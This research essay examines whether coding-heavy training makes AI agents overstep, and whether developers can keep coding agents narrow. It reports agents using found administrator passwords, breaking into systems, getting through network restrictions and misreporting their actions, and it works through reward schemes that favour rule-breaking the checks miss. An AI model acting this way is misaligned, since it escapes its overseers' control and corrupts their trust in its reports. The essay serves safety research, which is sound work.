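The hacking task and the false prompt explain most of what happened in Anthropic's incidents, and Claude needed only basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Nothing in Anthropic's account connects the behaviour to training on code. AISI's comparison is better in one respect, because several models worked on the same challenges. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others might come from its training, its greater ability to carry out a long plan, or chance across a few runs, and AISI does not claim to know which.

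None of these systems is a pure coding specialist, so the incidents cannot isolate the effect of coding-heavy training. OpenAI's curve of out-of-bounds probing combines many kinds of training task, but the company already has the records to separate coding tasks from the rest, and working tasks from broken ones. Doing so could show whether agents learned to overreach from software work in general or mainly from tasks they had no honest way to finish.

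## Can a developer keep a coding system narrow on purpose?

A developer could probably keep knowledge of a specialised subject, such as dangerous pathogens, out of a coding model without much difficulty. Keeping out knowledge of people would be much harder, because so much software work depends on understanding them. Developers can also restrict what an agent can access and train it to stay within its instructions, but customers pay for agents that finish more work with less supervision.

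### Removing a subject

The most direct method is to filter the unwanted subject out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strict version of their filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the total. On the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about it.

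In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier had to judge each word in context, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model filtered by removing whole documents matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects. Filtering worked better on larger models, although Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses.

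Unlearning starts from a finished model and adjusts its weights to suppress a subject. This is far cheaper than pretraining again, but easier to undo. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology in several ways. They then measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost knowledge:

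| Method | Text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out related sciences too | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to one part of the network, then deleting that part | 92 million tokens |

The paper introduces the last method, which handles mislabelled articles better than filtering does but slows learning about everything else by 6 per cent.

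Later training might restore the knowledge even if nobody is trying to. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, a method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the models pretrained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. A long run of reinforcement learning on code might undo unlearning in the same way, though it would probably change the model less than training it to imitate text does. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods also often impair a reasoning model's ability to reason, which a coding agent depends on.

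A developer could instead extract a specialist from a general model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions on the chosen subject. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of a model and retrains the rest. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) compared the two methods for predicting Python code. It tentatively found that pruning a model with about a billion parameters took less data than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. But after enough retraining, deleting random parts worked as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The network doesn't seem to store its Python skills separately from its other skills, so a developer can't count on pruning to remove the others. The paper didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside Python.

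They also found that a network may need broader training to learn a narrow skill. In a toy task, a network had to say whether 16 chosen digits in a longer string of zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Trained on this problem alone, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included four easier problems, each about four of those digits, 27 of 40 networks succeeded. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. Still, the result fits Surge AI's finding that training on office tasks improved coding. Narrowing a model's training may reduce the skill the developer wanted to keep.

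### Why people are harder to remove than pathogens

None of these researchers tried to remove knowledge about people, and their methods would probably work less well on it.

Facts about pathogens come from a small part of the training data and use distinctive terms, so a blocklist of those terms leaves most documents in. Even so, Shilov and colleagues note that only 44 per cent of what O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged was hazardous. A blocklist for knowledge of people would need words like "want", "think" and "promise", and would remove most text.

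Narrowing a system this way would also remove much of what makes a programmer useful. A coding agent has to work out what a request leaves unsaid, predict what users will do with a form, and recognise the doubt when a reviewer writes "happy to merge this if you're confident". To write good documentation, it has to predict what the reader doesn't know. Hubinger's STEM AI could do without these skills because it would work only on abstract problems, which most customers don't have.

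Persuasion is also more a way of using knowledge than a set of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on tendencies such as writing toxic text. They cite earlier work in which models pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic material were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Rathi and Radford attribute this to toxic text being made of words that models also learn from harmless text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) likewise treats removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language as different problems, because models represent the two differently. Manipulation is probably more like toxic language than like virology, since a message that pressures a reviewer uses much the same words as one that thanks her.

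A model may also get information from what it reads while working that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A coding agent constantly reads project discussions, which reveal a lot about who is overworked, who defers to whom and who approves things quickly.

A developer could use a narrower filter that removes only sales manuals, negotiation guides and propaganda. This might weaken specialised persuasion techniques with little harm to coding. But when AI out-persuaded elite debaters, it did so mostly by making many factual claims very quickly, and this filter would not affect that ability.

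### Training a model to stay within its task

Short training episodes help keep a model's aims narrow, but they give it little practice at the long jobs customers want done. Developers can instead change what they reward.

In the earlier example of the blocked build, two of eight attempts earned 1 by using an administrator's password, and six earned 0 for stopping to report the problem. If the developer instead gives 0.5 for reporting the problem and 0 for using the password, the algorithm standardises these rewards to about +0.6 for reporting and −1.7 for using the password, the reverse of before. A reward of 0.05 for reporting would have the same effect in this group, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

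The size of the penalty therefore matters less than whether the checks catch every use of the password. If they miss one of the two uses, that attempt still earns 1, and the values become +2 for the undetected use, −2 for the detected one and 0 for the six honest reports. Training then favours using passwords in ways the checks miss. Telling the model during training that shortcuts are allowed may prevent wider misconduct, but it doesn't teach the model to notice when it lacks permission to take one.

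Developers also don't want an agent that gives up at every obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to make a model persistent while keeping it within scope. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October and was expected to build into ChatGPT and Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it could carry on with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Yet NDTV Profit's *OpenAI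 Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard.

These accounts draw on one Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so we can't tell how large either change was or whether coding tasks contributed. But we would expect to see both changes together if training had rewarded finishing the job more reliably than it had penalised finishing it in the wrong ways. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression.

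Some of OpenAI's other results are more encouraging. In preliminary tests, Codex's instructions and software greatly reduced attacks outside the task. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in conversation also made a model more honest when it wrote code, though this broadened the model's values rather than narrowing its aims. Anthropic seems to have gone further in giving its models broad values. According to a Redwood Research essay, Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, intentionally gives its models long-run goals that hold across contexts, much more so than OpenAI's models. The essay's author thinks this makes problematic misalignment substantially more likely, but isn't that confident and says there isn't very good science either way.

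The argument against keeping an agent narrow is that if it cares only about its task, it has no reason of its own not to use a password it happens to find. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test. A developer may therefore want an agent with narrow goals whose scruples still apply outside its task, but it isn't obvious how to train those scruples without also broadening its goals.

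### Limiting access

Limits on access work regardless of a model's knowledge or goals, as long as nothing bypasses them. A developer can give an agent a copy of a project instead of the live one, network access only to named sites, and passwords that expire when the job ends. The developer can also have a person approve any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting data or publishing a package. OpenAI's agents organised themselves through shared storage, so agents that shouldn't cooperate need separate storage.

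These barriers are software, so they can have faults. Digital Trends reports that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, which led OpenAI to pause training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models.

These limits also make the agent less useful. If it asks for approval forty times a day, its supervisor will probably stop reading the requests. If it has no access to the live system, somebody else has to install its work. A company that bought an agent to save labour will be tempted to loosen the limits a little each time they get in the way, particularly after months without an accident.

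### From programming to office work

A developer that managed to build a narrow coding agent would still have a commercial reason to broaden it. Anthropic first sold Claude Code as a tool for programmers. In January 2026 it released Cowork, which uses the same underlying agent to work with documents, spreadsheets and other files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic said it did so because people had already started using Claude Code for work other than programming.

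Moving from coding to office work was a small technical step, since a coding agent can already do much of that work with short programs. The material changes more, because a folder of office files may contain salary negotiations, complaints and legal disputes, which a good assistant has to handle with some understanding of the people involved. Once customers pay for this kind of help, the developer has a reason to reward that understanding in training.

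Convenience is another commercial reason not to build a narrow coding system. A company can train one strong model and sell it for many purposes, as OpenAI plans to do by using GPT-6.1 Astra in both ChatGPT and Codex. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best systems in any particular domain are now general ones, so a company that insisted on a specialized model might end up with one that is worse at programming and has a smaller market.

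### Narrow systems that build general ones

An agent that only writes software could still help build a system that does much more. AI research involves a lot of programming, and a coding agent can prepare training data, write software for experiments or build the environments in which the next model practises. The next model's breadth depends on what its developers train it to do, so a narrow coding agent could help build an excellent negotiator.

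*AI 2027*, the scenario for which Kokotajlo's group made its forecast of AI goals, takes this path. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that AI companies in the scenario first automate coding, then the rest of AI research, and reach systems far better than people at every cognitive task within about a year. In the ending where the race continues, misaligned AIs design the next generation to share their goals.

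So far, faster coding has sped up AI progress much less than this. Redwood Research estimated in April 2026 that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive, but that overall AI progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and research also depends on computing power for experiments and on larger training runs. If better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress, as the essay suggests, then progress on algorithms was about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, it was 1.5 times as fast by early 2026.

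Anthropic's own figures suggest rapid change. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced the 26 per cent figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check could give quite a different number. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

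An agent can pass bad habits on to its successor without having any plans for it. Redwood Research describes AI-written code as generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood than code by human engineers. Suppose an agent whose only aim is to have its work accepted writes a thousand training tasks. If some of its tests are easy to cheat on and the reviewers don't notice, the next model will learn to cheat on them. That model could end up misaligned even if the agent's aims were entirely narrow.

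### The experiment that would settle most

Most of the evidence about coding-heavy training comes from models that differ in several ways at once. Training one copy of a model on software and another on work with people would avoid this, and five copies would show more. Each would get the same amount of computation but a different mix of tasks:

| Copy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 90 per cent software tasks, including the faulty ones that usually get through |
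| Clean coding | The same mix, without tasks that are impossible or easy to cheat on |
| People | 90 per cent sales, negotiation and managing staff |
| Mixed | Half software, half work with people |
| Control | None |

All five copies would get the same short training in how to use tools and follow instructions, so that the control could take the same tests as the others. Comparing the first two copies would separate the effect of software work from the effect of bad tasks.

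Researchers would then give every copy the same tests of theory of mind and persuasion, with equal limits on message length and speed. To test whether each copy stayed within its scope, they would give it jobs in software and elsewhere that it couldn't finish within its permissions, and count how often it asked, gave up or broke the rules. To test for instrumental behaviour, they would count how often it sought access it didn't need, and use Højmark and colleagues' method to check whether it did so only to please the grader.

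The experiment would have to be fairly large. Researchers would need roughly 750 independent tasks per copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a copy that oversteps in 3 per cent of tasks and one that oversteps in 6 per cent. They would also need several training runs for each mix, because two runs on the same tasks can turn out differently. If the copies were given equal computation, the coding copies might complete far fewer tasks than the people copy, because software attempts can be very long. Some runs should therefore match the number of tasks instead.

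An outside group could probably afford a version the size of Surge AI's run, which used 1,700 tasks. AI companies could look for slower changes by testing copies of a model saved at different points in a full-sized run.
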